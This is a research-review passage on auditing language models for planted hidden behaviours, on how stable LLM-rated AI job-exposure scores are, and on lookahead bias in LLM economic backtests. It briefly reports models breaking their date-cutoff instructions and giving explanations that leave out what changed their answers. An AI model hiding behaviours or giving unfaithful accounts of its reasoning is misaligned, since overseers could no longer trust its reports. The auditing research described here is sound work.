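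The experiments show that a tool's score on models made with one method is a poor guide to its score on models made with another, even when the behaviour is equally strong. The models were small and their behaviours were harmless and all planted, so the experiments do not measure the difference between planted and natural behaviours.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak to serve as a known answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on 13 AuditBench models built on Qwen3 14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and the researchers had to be confident that it did so at least 20 percentage points more often than ordinary Qwen3. Only seven passed. The check did not cover the Llama versions, which produced the success rates above, but an agent that fails to find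 a behaviour may sometimes be examining a model that seldom shows it.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

The August 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, tests whether tools help predict how an ordinary model, with no planted behaviours, responds to a changed prompt. The researchers ran Gemma 3 27B 30 times on each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out unexpected behaviours and typically ran 10 to 15 experiments on each, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

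The researchers turned experiments into claims that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the cases in between. For example, renaming the inputs of the random-number program changed Gemma's error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true. The false claims are not obviously false, because Opus had thought those edits worth trying.

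A second model, the predictor, then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The table gives the AUROC for 1,294 claims. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| What the predictor used | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
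|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

The uplift was slightly negative in all nine comparisons, and clearly negative for Gemini with either autoencoder. For Opus it was −0.004 with the oracle, −0.006 with the natural language autoencoder and −0.002 with the sparse autoencoder, all too small to matter. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 work on improving the instructions for a night.

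The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy on false claims rose from 74 to 81 percent, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 73 to 63 percent. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers, so Opus predicted that the name would stay after an edit elsewhere in the prompt. But Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting removed it.

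Karvonen and colleagues think these tools work better on planted behaviours because the auditor can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt, such as a secret word the model has learned to hide. In an ordinary conversation, the cause of the model's behaviour is usually in the prompt, so the auditor learns little from finding the related concept active. This would explain why the same kinds of tools did better in auditing games, although discovering a behaviour is also a different task from predicting the effect of an edit.

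The researchers also doubt that auditors much need the tools to suggest causes. They described four behaviours from Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five guesses per attempt. For the English message that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian, Claude Opus 4.1 suggested the faulty training data as its first guess in 9 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in 3 of 10. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the causes easier to guess. Still, an auditor could probably have thought of searching the training data without reading any activations.

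The study leaves open whether better tools could do more. The predictor could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering and the circuit tests described earlier. Changing activations would have come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. An auditor who can run the prompt has little reason to predict the result, since a complete investigation cost only about one or two dollars in Opus fees.

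The tools had not improved predictions, but training did. After training on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. However, Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour equally well after training on the same kind of claims about Qwen. There was therefore no sign that Qwen used information about itself that another model could not learn from Qwen's past behaviour.

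## Replication studies of AI job-exposure scores

Economists who ask a language model how exposed a job is to AI cannot check the rating against a known answer, because nobody can observe a job's true exposure. The organisers of an auditing game do have a known answer, since they planted it themselves. Economists can still test whether the rating replicates by giving another model the same tasks and instructions.

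### From task labels to an employment estimate

An exposure score estimates how far AI could assist with or perform the tasks of an occupation. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI researchers. They started from O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation, and had both people and GPT-4 apply these labels:

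| Label | Meaning | Points |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A language model can't halve the time the work takes without lowering its quality | 0 |
| E1 | A language model can do so by itself | 1 |
| E2 | A language model can do so only with additional software | 0.5 |

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks:

score = share of E1 tasks + 0.5 × share of E2 tasks

Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. One model labels five of them E1 and two E2, so the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Another labels one task E1 and three E2, so the score is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. The half weight for E2 is a convention. If E2 counted fully, the scores would be 0.70 and 0.40, and if it didn't count at all, they would be 0.50 and 0.10.

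Economists then use the scores to estimate whether employment changed more in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A common form of the regression is

employment = occupation effect + year effect + b × (score × after) + error

where "after" is 1 for the years following the release and 0 for earlier years. Suppose employment in the ten-task job fell by 2 percent, while employment in a second job, which both models score at 0.10, rose by 1 percent. The first model's scores give b = −3 / (0.60 − 0.10) = −6 percent per unit of exposure, and the second model's give −3 / (0.25 − 0.10) = −20 percent. The employment data are the same in both calculations.

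*AI Exposure Scores* (2026) points out that the original scores describe what a language model could do in early 2023, measured against American task lists. Researchers still use them. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's ratings as its main measure of exposure. A high score also does not imply that a job will disappear, since work that takes half the time may become cheaper and attract more customers.

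### Three models with the same instructions

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, repeated the rating exercise with three newer models, giving all three the same tasks and rubric. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, identify the models as GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5.

| What they compared | Result |
|---|---|
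| Task labels | The models agreed on 57 to 73 percent |
| Mean exposure | 0.14 to 0.51, a 3.6-fold difference |
| Employment coefficients for individuals | Up to 2.4 times as large with one model's scores as with another's |
| Employment estimate for counties | Significant and negative with some scores, insignificant and positive with others |

The agreement on labels is not unusually low. GPT-4 and the human raters in the original study agreed on 66 percent of work activities, which is in the middle of the new range. The disagreements are a problem because they went in the same direction. In the ten-task example, the two models could agree on as many as six labels, but the first model rates the job higher on the other four, which more than doubles the score. If each model had given the higher rating on two of those four tasks, the scores could have been equal.

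The gaps between models' scores are especially wide for some white-collar jobs. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 had rated economists as 10 percent exposed, while GPT-5 gave just over 50 percent and Claude 80 percent. Claude rated managers, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini gave them very low scores. The two models may have interpreted the question differently. For example, one may have taken "supervising staff" to mean writing schedules and the other to mean dealing with people.

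Newer models might give higher scores because AI can do more than it could in 2023. GPT-5's scores fit this explanation, averaging about twice GPT-4's. But Gemini 2.5 is also much newer than GPT-4 and gave the lowest scores of the three new models. The Financial Times adds that GPT-4's ratings came closest to measured use of AI, although the newer ratings may better match later use.

The county estimate changes sign, but the positive estimate is not statistically significant, so it is compatible with no effect or a small negative one. Yin's summary in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), that exposure "predicted employment gains" under one model, is therefore too strong. That article also describes 14 to 51 percent as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, whereas the working paper's abstract refers to mean exposure. Northwestern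 University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives a separate range for high-risk occupations, from 3 percent with one model to 51 percent with another.

### Why the errors matter

In the simplest kind of measurement error, a rating equals the true exposure plus random noise. The noise makes the estimated effect too small but doesn't change its sign. A model's errors may follow a pattern, which economists call non-classical measurement error. Write the rating as x = λE + v, where E is the true exposure, λ is how strongly the rating responds to it, and v is the rest of the error. If v has no correlation with E, the regression estimates, in large samples,

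b = [βλ Var(E) + Cov(v, ε)] / [λ² Var(E) + Var(v)]

Here β is the true effect of exposure on employment, and ε stands for everything else that affects employment. Suppose β is −1, Var(E) is 4 and Var(v) is 1:

| Type of rater | λ | Cov(v, ε) | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scale, random noise | 1 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Halves the differences between jobs | 0.5 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Doubles the differences between jobs | 2 | 0 | −0.47 |
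| Correct scale, overrates jobs that are growing anyway | 1 | 5 | +0.20 |

The first three rows show that a difference in scale alone can make one coefficient twice as large as another. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation before the regression removes much of this difference, but it doesn't fix the change of sign in the last row. The sign could change if a model overrates managers' exposure to AI while firms are hiring more managers for unrelated reasons.

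Taking the average of several models is an obvious remedy, but it removes only the errors that differ between them. Henseke, Davies and colleagues, in *Nine Raters, One Index*, write the rating that model r gives a task in a particular occupation as

rating = true exposure + b + δ(r) + u(r)

In this formula, b is an error shared by all models, not the regression coefficient above. δ(r) is an error typical of one company's models or one version, and u(r) is specific to that model and task. Suppose the true exposure is 0.30, every model overrates it by 0.15, and the remaining errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.12. A single model's score will usually fall between 0.33 and 0.57. The average of nine models will usually fall between 0.41 and 0.49, which looks more precise but is still about 0.15 too high.

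Language models could plausibly share an error because they learn from largely the same articles about which jobs AI threatens. Henseke and colleagues checked for this by comparing their index with the original scores. It correlated almost equally with the human ratings (0.758) and GPT-4's (0.753), so it does not simply reproduce ratings that only language models would give. But the human raters may have read similar articles, so the comparison can't rule out a shared error.

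### Rankings and levels

Some later evidence suggests that models agree much more closely than Yin and colleagues found. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink asked three models from 2026 how easily developers could train AI to do each of 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning. Across 894 occupations, the models' scores correlated with each other at 0.965 to 0.971. Their average scores were also fairly close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

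This rubric is different, however, and part of it makes agreement easier. The models first decide whether a task requires a physical body, and they score it zero if it does. Any two of the models agreed on this decision for at least 93.6 percent of tasks, and about 43 percent of tasks were scored zero for this reason. The correlation near 0.97 therefore partly reflects agreement that jobs such as dishwashing and stonemasonry are physical. Averaging about 20 tasks per occupation also cancels some of the disagreement, since the correlations for single tasks were only 0.87 to 0.90.

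Much of the correlation between the new index and the original scores came from physical tasks. The new index had a correlation of 0.912 with GPT-4's scores across all tasks, but only 0.379 once the researchers removed the physical ones. With the human scores, the correlation fell from 0.854 to −0.102. A high correlation across all occupations is therefore weak evidence of agreement about office work, which is the subject of most of the dispute. The drop does not show that either index is wrong, because the two measure different things.

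Henseke and colleagues ran a closer test, using nine models from three companies and a rubric derived from the original one. The models rated 44 general tasks in each of 25 occupational groups, and the researchers weighted the tasks by how important British workers said they were. Correlations between the models' rankings ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, but the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 varied across models from less than 0.1 percent to 38 percent.

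These results are compatible. Suppose one model scores four jobs at 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, and another scores them at 0.05, 0.20, 0.36 and 0.48. The rankings are identical, but the first model puts two jobs above 0.5 and the second puts none. A cutoff can turn a modest difference in scale into a large difference in the share of jobs counted as exposed. Changing the rubric can have the same effect. When Henseke and colleagues required a time saving of 50 percent instead of 25 percent, the share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.9.

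Levels don't always diverge this much. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.81 for a single model's exposure ratings, based on fourteen models' ratings of Chinese job advertisements. The reliability measure normally penalises differences in level as well as order.

Yin told Northwestern University that the models' rankings "barely correlate with each other", which conflicts with these studies. The rubric may explain part of the conflict. Yin and colleagues made each model choose a single label, while Henseke and colleagues asked for the probability of each label, so borderline tasks could receive scores between 0, 0.5 and 1. When Henseke and colleagues gave one of their models the original single-label rubric, its ratings correlated at only 0.57 with those it gave under the probability rubric, a lower correlation than between any two of the nine models.

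They also measured which changes affect the ranking most. The table shows how reliably a single rating reproduces the ranking of the 1,100 task-occupation pairs, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| What changes | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Random seed, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random seed, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, within OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
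| Model version, within Google | 0.745 |

Resampling one model, as described earlier, would therefore make the ratings look more reliable than they are. Switching to another Google model changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model, so a panel needs older and newer versions as well as models from different companies.

### Carrying the disagreement into the estimates

Researchers can run the whole analysis once with each model's scores and report every result. To summarise them, Henseke and colleagues adapted a formula that the statistician Donald Rubin developed for missing data:

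total variance = W + (1 + 1/m) × B

The total variance of the combined estimate is W + (1 + 1/m)B, where W is the average sampling variance, B is the variance of the estimates between models, and m is the number of models. If three models lead to estimates of −2, −3 and −4, each with a standard error of 1, then W = 1, B = 1 and the total variance is 1 + 4/3 = 2.33. The combined estimate is −3 with a standard error of 1.53 instead of 1, and 57 percent of its variance comes from the choice of model.

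They applied this to British pay and online job advertisements after 2022. The estimates compare an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. The estimates are in log points, so −0.020 means about 2 percent less.

| Outcome | Combined estimate (standard error) | Range across the nine models | Variance due to choice of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | −0.020 (0.007) | −0.023 to −0.018 | 5 percent |
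| New job advertisements | −0.137 (0.033) | All negative | 92 percent |
| New job advertisements, allowing for remote work | +0.094 (0.069) | −0.015 to +0.167 | 98 percent |

The pay result barely depends on the model, but that doesn't mean AI caused it, because the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had been narrowing since 2017.

For job advertisements, the results changed once the researchers allowed jobs that people can do from home to follow their own path over time. Seven of the nine models then gave significant positive estimates, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave estimates just below zero. An economist who had used only one model could have reported either a clear increase or no change, with no sign that the choice of model mattered. Exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.82 across these occupations, so allowing for remote work removes most of what the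 models agree on, and the result then depends on where they disagree.

The combined standard error covers only these nine models. Henseke and colleagues chose them deliberately rather than at random, so the usual interpretation of a confidence interval does not apply. The method also cannot detect an error that all nine share.

### Exposure to AI or office work?

Even if every model gave the same scores, those scores might not measure exposure to AI. Rai's *Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* compared GPT-4's scores and an older index based on human abilities with simple measures of how much thinking or manual work a job involves. Both indices largely reflected how much thinking a job involves, whereas an index built from patents did not. A fall in employment among high-scoring jobs could therefore be due to something other than AI that affected office work after 2022, such as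 the end of a hiring boom.

Remote work is the rival explanation with the most direct evidence. Henseke and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work, not AI exposure, accounted for the decline in early-career hiring. According to the Financial Times, Lambert and Schindler measured remote work using job advertisements that offered remote or hybrid work, while earlier studies had relied on people's judgments of which jobs could be remote. The timing also raises doubts about AI as the only cause, since *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) places the start of the decline before the chatbot existed.

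The scores do contain some information about AI use. In the British survey, workers in more exposed jobs were more likely to report using AI software, but no more likely to use automated machinery. The difference in AI use between the upper and lower quartiles of exposure was 22.6 percentage points, or 14.9 points after the researchers adjusted for workers' use of other digital tools. About a third of the association may reflect computer-based work in general.

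Adding a control for cognitive work or remote work to an employment regression is sensible, but if AI affects some jobs because they consist of writing and analysis, the control will remove part of the effect that the economist wants to measure. A result that remains after adding the control is stronger evidence than one that disappears, though its disappearance does not show that AI had no effect.

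### Scores based on observed use

Researchers can look at what people use AI for instead of asking what it could do. Anthropic's Economic Index does this by matching anonymised conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. The matching still depends on a model's judgment, because a program called Clio converts each conversation and task description into a list of numbers, then assigns the conversation to the task with the most similar list. A request to shorten a wedding speech might be counted as the work of a professional editor.

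*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) cites evidence that such errors are common. In one classification of ChatGPT conversations, more than 15 percent were assigned to the task "Edit written materials or documents", although only 1.6 percent of workers are in occupations that include it. When Henseke and colleagues compared their scores with Claude conversations, the association was positive with each of three classifiers, but its strength varied. A job task one interquartile range higher in exposure ranked 0.51 interquartile ranges higher in use when a Gemini model did the matching, 0.58 with a DeepSeek model and 0.39 with a simpler text-similarity program.

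Yin and Ogut focus on a different problem, which is that the users of a chatbot are not a cross-section of workers. They compare each occupation's share of conversations with its share of US employment:

| Occupational group | Share of Claude consumer conversations | Share of employment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 32 percent | 3.4 percent | 9.4 |
| Food preparation | 0.7 percent | 8.8 percent | 0.08 |

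In their model, the measured exposure is roughly the true exposure multiplied by this ratio. If both groups had a true exposure of 0.5, the measured values would be 4.7 and 0.04 before any rescaling. Collecting more conversations from the same users would not correct this distortion.

To test how much the choice of measure matters, Yin and Ogut ran the same employment regression on data for 13.1 million people with ten different usage-based measures. All ten gave negative coefficients, but the largest was 1.9 times the size of the smallest. With Claude's consumer conversations, the estimated fall in employment grew from 0.12 to 0.22 percentage points between the first and fifth releases of the index. They then combined conversation shares with GPT-4's original scores, separately for Claude's consumer and business users. The consumer version gave significant negative estimates. Estimates from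 the business version were positive but insignificant, and too imprecise to count as evidence of growth.

One proposed correction divides each measure by the ratio in the table. This cut the estimated effect by 93 percent for a combined Anthropic measure and by 42 percent for one based on Microsoft Copilot. The correction assumes that workers who use the chatbot do the same mix of tasks as colleagues who don't. It may also introduce a new distortion, because the corrected ranking put customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations, at the top. For a measure that consists only of conversation shares, the correction returns each occupation's share of employment, which doesn't measure exposure to AI.

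Other researchers combine usage data with ratings. Anthropic (2026) introduced Observed Exposure, a score that counts how many of the tasks AI could speed up appear in real use. It reports that 97 percent of the tasks observed in its earlier data had an E1 or E2 label. This supports the labels in one direction only, since many tasks with those labels may never appear in use. For example, authorising drug refills has an E1 label, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* warns that such a hybrid score is not independent evidence of adoption, because it already includes the theoretical ratings. Mouchel (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, suggests keeping task ratings but basing them on external evidence of what current systems can do, and repeating them as the technology changes.

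### The Stanford "Canaries" study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford, contains the best-known employment result that uses exposure scores. It reports that employment of young workers fell in occupations highly exposed to AI. The decline remained when the researchers controlled for shocks that affected a whole firm at a given time, which makes interest rates or a bad year at particular companies less likely explanations.

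According to Henseke and colleagues, the study uses the Eloundou scores that GPT-4 produced. It also uses data on Claude conversations to separate occupations where AI mainly automates work from those where it mainly assists people. Employment of young workers fell in the first group and grew where AI use was most assistive. Both measures therefore rely on a model's classifications, and the second also depends on who uses Claude.

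Yin and colleagues reran their own regressions with different scores, but not the Stanford regressions, so their replication does not show whether the Canaries result would hold with different scores. The large differences in level need not affect a study that only ranks occupations by exposure. Differences in ranking could, especially if they move occupations that employ many young people, such as customer service, into or out of the most exposed group.

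In Yin and Ogut's results for workers under 25, the employment coefficient was positive with the combined Anthropic measure and negative with the Copilot measure. This shows that results for young workers can depend on the measure, but it is not a failed replication of the Stanford study, because Yin and Ogut used a general population survey and a simpler design. Controlling for firms doesn't rule out remote work as an explanation either, because a firm may cut its junior remote jobs and keep its junior on-site jobs. A direct test would repeat the Stanford analysis with scores from several models and a separate control for remote work.

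### Retraining, education and policy

Any plan that depends on the number of exposed jobs has a weak basis. In a country with 30 million jobs, the British range of less than 0.1 to 38 percent would mean anywhere from fewer than 30,000 to 11.4 million highly exposed jobs. The most quoted figures from the original study are also shares of workers above a cutoff. Cohere (2026), an AI company, summarises them as 80 percent of US workers with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed and 19 percent with at least half. If a finance ministry used such a share to forecast unemployment benefits, its forecast would depend on one model's scale and one choice of cutoff.

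Rankings are a better basis for deciding whom to help first, provided that several models produce similar ones, but relying on them can still misdirect money. Yin and Ogut divided a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund among exposed occupations. When they used a ranking based on chatbot users, $3.9 billion went to occupations that did not count as exposed in the ranking corrected for employment. The correction has problems of its own, so this figure measures how much the two rankings differ, not how much money would be wasted.

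Schools and students wait longer to see the results of their decisions. A student who starts an economics degree this year will look for work several years from now. The available exposure ratings for economists range from 10 to 80 percent, and they apply to AI systems that will be out of date by then. The choice of index can matter as much as the choice of model. *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, notes that older measures of automation identified low-paid routine work as exposed, while recent ones identify analytical and managerial jobs.

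Yin advises governments not to base training or education policy on a single model's estimate, and advises researchers to publish the range of estimates. A range conveys the uncertainty better, but exposure scores still do not forecast employment. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* notes that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI from other influences on the economy. A training agency could use the scores to choose which occupations to examine, then check vacancies and ask employers in those occupations before paying for courses.

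## Backtests of economic forecasts: prediction or memory

Economists can check a language model's forecast of next year's inflation against the rate that a statistics office later publishes, whereas they cannot observe a job's true exposure to AI. To avoid waiting a year for each result, they usually run a backtest, which tests the model on past dates, but the model may have read the outcomes in training.

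### Why a language model can't replay the past

To backtest a statistical model from the end of 2005, an economist estimates it on data up to that point and records its forecast for 2006. She then adds the 2006 figures, estimates the model again and forecasts 2007. The 2006 outcome can't affect the 2006 forecast, because she adds it only after recording that forecast.

A language model with a training cutoff in 2025 has learned from almost twenty years of articles about 2006. An economist can begin a prompt with "Today is 31 December 2005", but the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Training a separate model for each forecast date would solve the problem, but it is far too expensive at the size of the leading models.

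*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) distinguishes two errors that can result. Lookahead bias occurs when the model uses information from after the forecast date. Context bias can occur when the forecast date is inside the training period, because the model may have absorbed policy speeches, medical reports and other background that the prompt doesn't mention. A forecaster at the time could have had this background, so using it isn't lookahead bias. But the model won't have such background for forecast dates after its training cutoff, so the backtest can still overstate how well it will do on them.

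Economists knew early on that a model might remember past outcomes rather than predict them. In *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations*, Bybee (2023) gave GPT-3.5 articles from The Wall Street Journal, 300 for each month from 1984 to 2021, and asked how each would affect quantities such as consumer prices. The answers resembled those in surveys of investors and professional forecasters. They still did for articles published after the model's training period, which is evidence against memory as the explanation. But this resemblance does not show that a model's forecasts are accurate. When Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) tested ChatGPT on US inflation in *ChatMacro*, it matched existing benchmarks in prompted backtests but was largely inaccurate in real time.

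### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, state what has to hold for a backtest to be valid. They call the condition "no training leakage". In simplified form, it requires the following bias to be zero:

bias = average of [error × (P(t | sampled) / P(t) − 1)]

Here t is 1 if the model's training data contained the outcome for a given quarter and 0 if not. P(t) is the probability of that value among all the quarters the economist cares about, and P(t | sampled) is its probability among the quarters in her backtest.

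Suppose she cares equally about past quarters, which the training data cover, and future ones, which they don't. The model's typical error is 0.2 percentage points for the past quarters and 1.0 for the future ones, so its true average error is 0.6. Her backtest contains only past quarters. The term in round brackets is then 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for past quarters and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for future ones:

bias = 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.0 × (−1) = −0.4

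The backtest shows an error of 0.2, which is 0.4 too low. If the model's error had been 1.0 in both periods, the bias would have been zero despite the overlap between the training data and the backtest. Overlap therefore biases the estimate only if the model performs differently on outcomes that were in its training data.

The economist usually can't calculate this bias, because she doesn't know what the training data contained or how large the errors on unseen quarters will be. Ludwig and colleagues compare the problem to omitted variable bias, the distortion in a regression that leaves out a relevant factor. She can avoid the bias by choosing a model with a documented cutoff and testing it only on later dates, but that may leave very few quarters to test.

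### What models recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) argue in *The Memorization Problem* that once a model has seen the outcome for a period, the data can't show how well it can forecast that period. A correct "forecast" for 2009 could come from good economic judgment or from repeating what the model read.

Experiments by Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that memory is a realistic explanation for successful backtests. Models recalled exact values of economic and financial series from before their training cutoffs. For example, GPT-4o gave closing levels of the S&P 500 share index with an error of less than 1 percent inside its training period and did much worse afterwards, according to the summary in Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), *MemGuard-Alpha*. Instructing the models to ignore information after a historical cutoff date did not prevent this recall. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that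 such tests give only a lower bound on what a model has stored, since a figure it fails to produce when asked directly may still influence a forecast.

Recall can also be imprecise. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) of the Federal Reserve found in *Total Recall?* that models recalled some recent US statistics precisely but did worse on older ones. The models mixed first estimates with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for earlier and later periods. Suppose a quarter's growth was first estimated at 2.0 percent and later revised to 3.0 percent. A model that recalls 2.5 percent gives a figure that no forecaster saw at the time and that partly reflects the later revision.

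The models could often recall when a statistic came out. But an economy has many statistics, and a small chance of error on each adds up. Crane and colleagues conclude that on any given day a model is likely to treat some unreleased data as already available. For example, if a model had an independent 3 percent chance of getting each of 40 release dates wrong, it would have about a 70 percent chance (1 − 0.97⁴⁰) of making at least one mistake.

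### A correct forecast for May 2006

Eliseev and Seleznev, of the Bank of Russia, gave the model Kimi-K2 Instruct a prompt dated 15 May 2005 that listed the Federal Reserve's interest rate as 3.0 percent, US growth as 3.6 percent and inflation as 3.5 percent. They told the model to use no other knowledge from after 15 May 2002 and to forecast the interest rate for 15 May 2006.

Kimi-K2 forecast 5.0 percent. Its explanation, which began "based only on information available through 15 May 2002", was that growth and inflation were both high, so the central bank would probably raise the rate by a quarter of a point at each of its eight scheduled meetings, and 3.0 + 8 × 0.25 = 5.0. The Federal Reserve did so, and the rate was 5 percent on 15 May 2006.

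This looks suspicious, but the reasoning is ordinary economics and could have produced the right answer without any memory of 2006. To see how little one forecast reveals, suppose the economist runs the prompt 100 times. She then runs it another 100 times with the same statistics but with the date changed to 2030, and gets these invented results:

| Date in the prompt | 4.0 percent | 4.5 percent | 5.0 percent | 5.5 percent |
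|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 10 |
| February 2030 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

With the 2030 date, the model can't be recalling the answer, because nobody has published the interest rate for 2031, but it still forecasts 5.0 in 30 runs. A single forecast of 5.0 is only twice as likely with the real date as with the false one, so it hardly helps to distinguish memory from reasoning. The two rows together are much better evidence. The statistics are the same in both, yet 30 more of the 100 forecasts are 5.0 with the real date. If the model had used only the statistics and general economic knowledge from before 2002, the date should have made no difference.

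### The fake date test

Eliseev and Seleznev turned this comparison into a formal test. They asked Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, all leading open models in 2025, for one-year forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and economic growth. The test covered 80 real dates at quarterly intervals from May 2005 to February 2025. Using the statistics available at each date, they drew 100 forecasts with the real date in the prompt and 100 with the date changed to 15 February 2030. In both prompts, they told the models not to use knowledge from after a cutoff three years before the real date.

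The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic measures how far apart two such sets of forecasts are. In the invented example, the shares of forecasts at or below each value are 10, 30, 90 and 100 percent with the real date, and 30, 60, 90 and 100 percent with the false one. The statistic is the largest gap between these shares, which is 60 − 30 = 30 percentage points, at a forecast of 4.5 percent.

Random sampling could also produce a gap. To find out how often, the researchers pooled the 200 forecasts, split them at random into two new groups of 100 and measured the gap again. They did this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of splits with a gap at least as large as the original. In the example above, fewer than one split in 1,000 would have a gap of at least 30 points.

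With 80 dates, a few small p-values will turn up by chance. The researchers therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The smallest p-value that 10,000 shuffles can give is about 0.0001, which becomes 0.008 when multiplied by 80. All nine combinations of model and variable came out at 0.008 or less, so none of the three models passed. A million shuffles for one date, November 2008, lowered the upper limit on the corrected p-value to 0.00008.

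A model fails this test if its forecasts clearly differ on even one of the 80 dates, so the verdict alone is a poor measure of how serious the problem is. But the forecasts differed markedly on many dates, most of all around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic in 2020. From 2010 to 2012, when the actual interest rate stayed close to zero, the interest rate forecasts with a real date were nearly always close to zero too, while those with the false date were often higher.

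### Reading the explanations

To find out why the forecasts differed, Eliseev and Seleznev read a random sample of replies for two dates.

| Date of the statistics | Interest rate | Growth | Inflation | Effect of giving the real date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | 1 percent | 0.8 percent | 3.7 percent | Lower forecasts for all three variables |
| May 2021 | 0 percent | 0.4 percent | 4.2 percent | Higher forecasts for growth |

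The two sets of statistics are fairly similar. The models usually treated them as the start of a recession when the date given was November 2008, and as a recovery from the pandemic when it was May 2021. When the date was 2030, the models had no known events to connect the numbers to, and they judged inflation to be the greater danger for the 2008 statistics.

Kimi-K2 often wrote openly about events that its instructions ruled out, such as the stress in the financial system before November 2008. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so less often. It argued that an interest rate as low as 1 percent pointed to a recession, a seemingly reasonable inference from the prompt, but it drew a different conclusion when given the same rate with the date 2030. As in the hint tests described earlier, the written explanation could leave out something that had changed the answer, and the omission became apparent only when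 the date was changed.

The financial stress of 2008 in these examples came after the cutoff in the instructions but before the forecast date, so an economist writing in November 2008 would have known about it. Using it broke the instructions, but it doesn't show that the models used knowledge from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev found only a few direct references to anything later than that date. They don't take this as proof that the models ignored later events, which could have influenced the forecasts without being mentioned.

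### The second test and the oil price

A second version of the test moves the cutoff to the forecast date, which is how economists normally write such prompts. A model may now use knowledge of the pandemic in a forecast from May 2021. All three models failed again. In this version, a difference in results between the real and the false date can come from lookahead bias, context bias or both, and the test can't separate them.

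In the clearest case of lookahead bias, Qwen3 received the statistics for August 2008, when inflation was 5.5 percent, and had to forecast inflation for July 2009. Oil prices had begun to fall only a few weeks earlier, and according to Eliseev and Seleznev, neither futures prices nor analysts' reports made the coming drop obvious. The model's explanation nevertheless cited "the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices in late 2008 and early 2009".

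The model forecast inflation of 2.1 percent, with deflation unlikely. US consumer prices fell by 2.1 percent in the year to July 2009. The model had used information from after the forecast date and still missed by more than four percentage points. A large error in a backtest therefore does not rule out lookahead bias, and the correct forecast for 2006 did not prove that the model had relied on memory.

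### Assumptions behind the test

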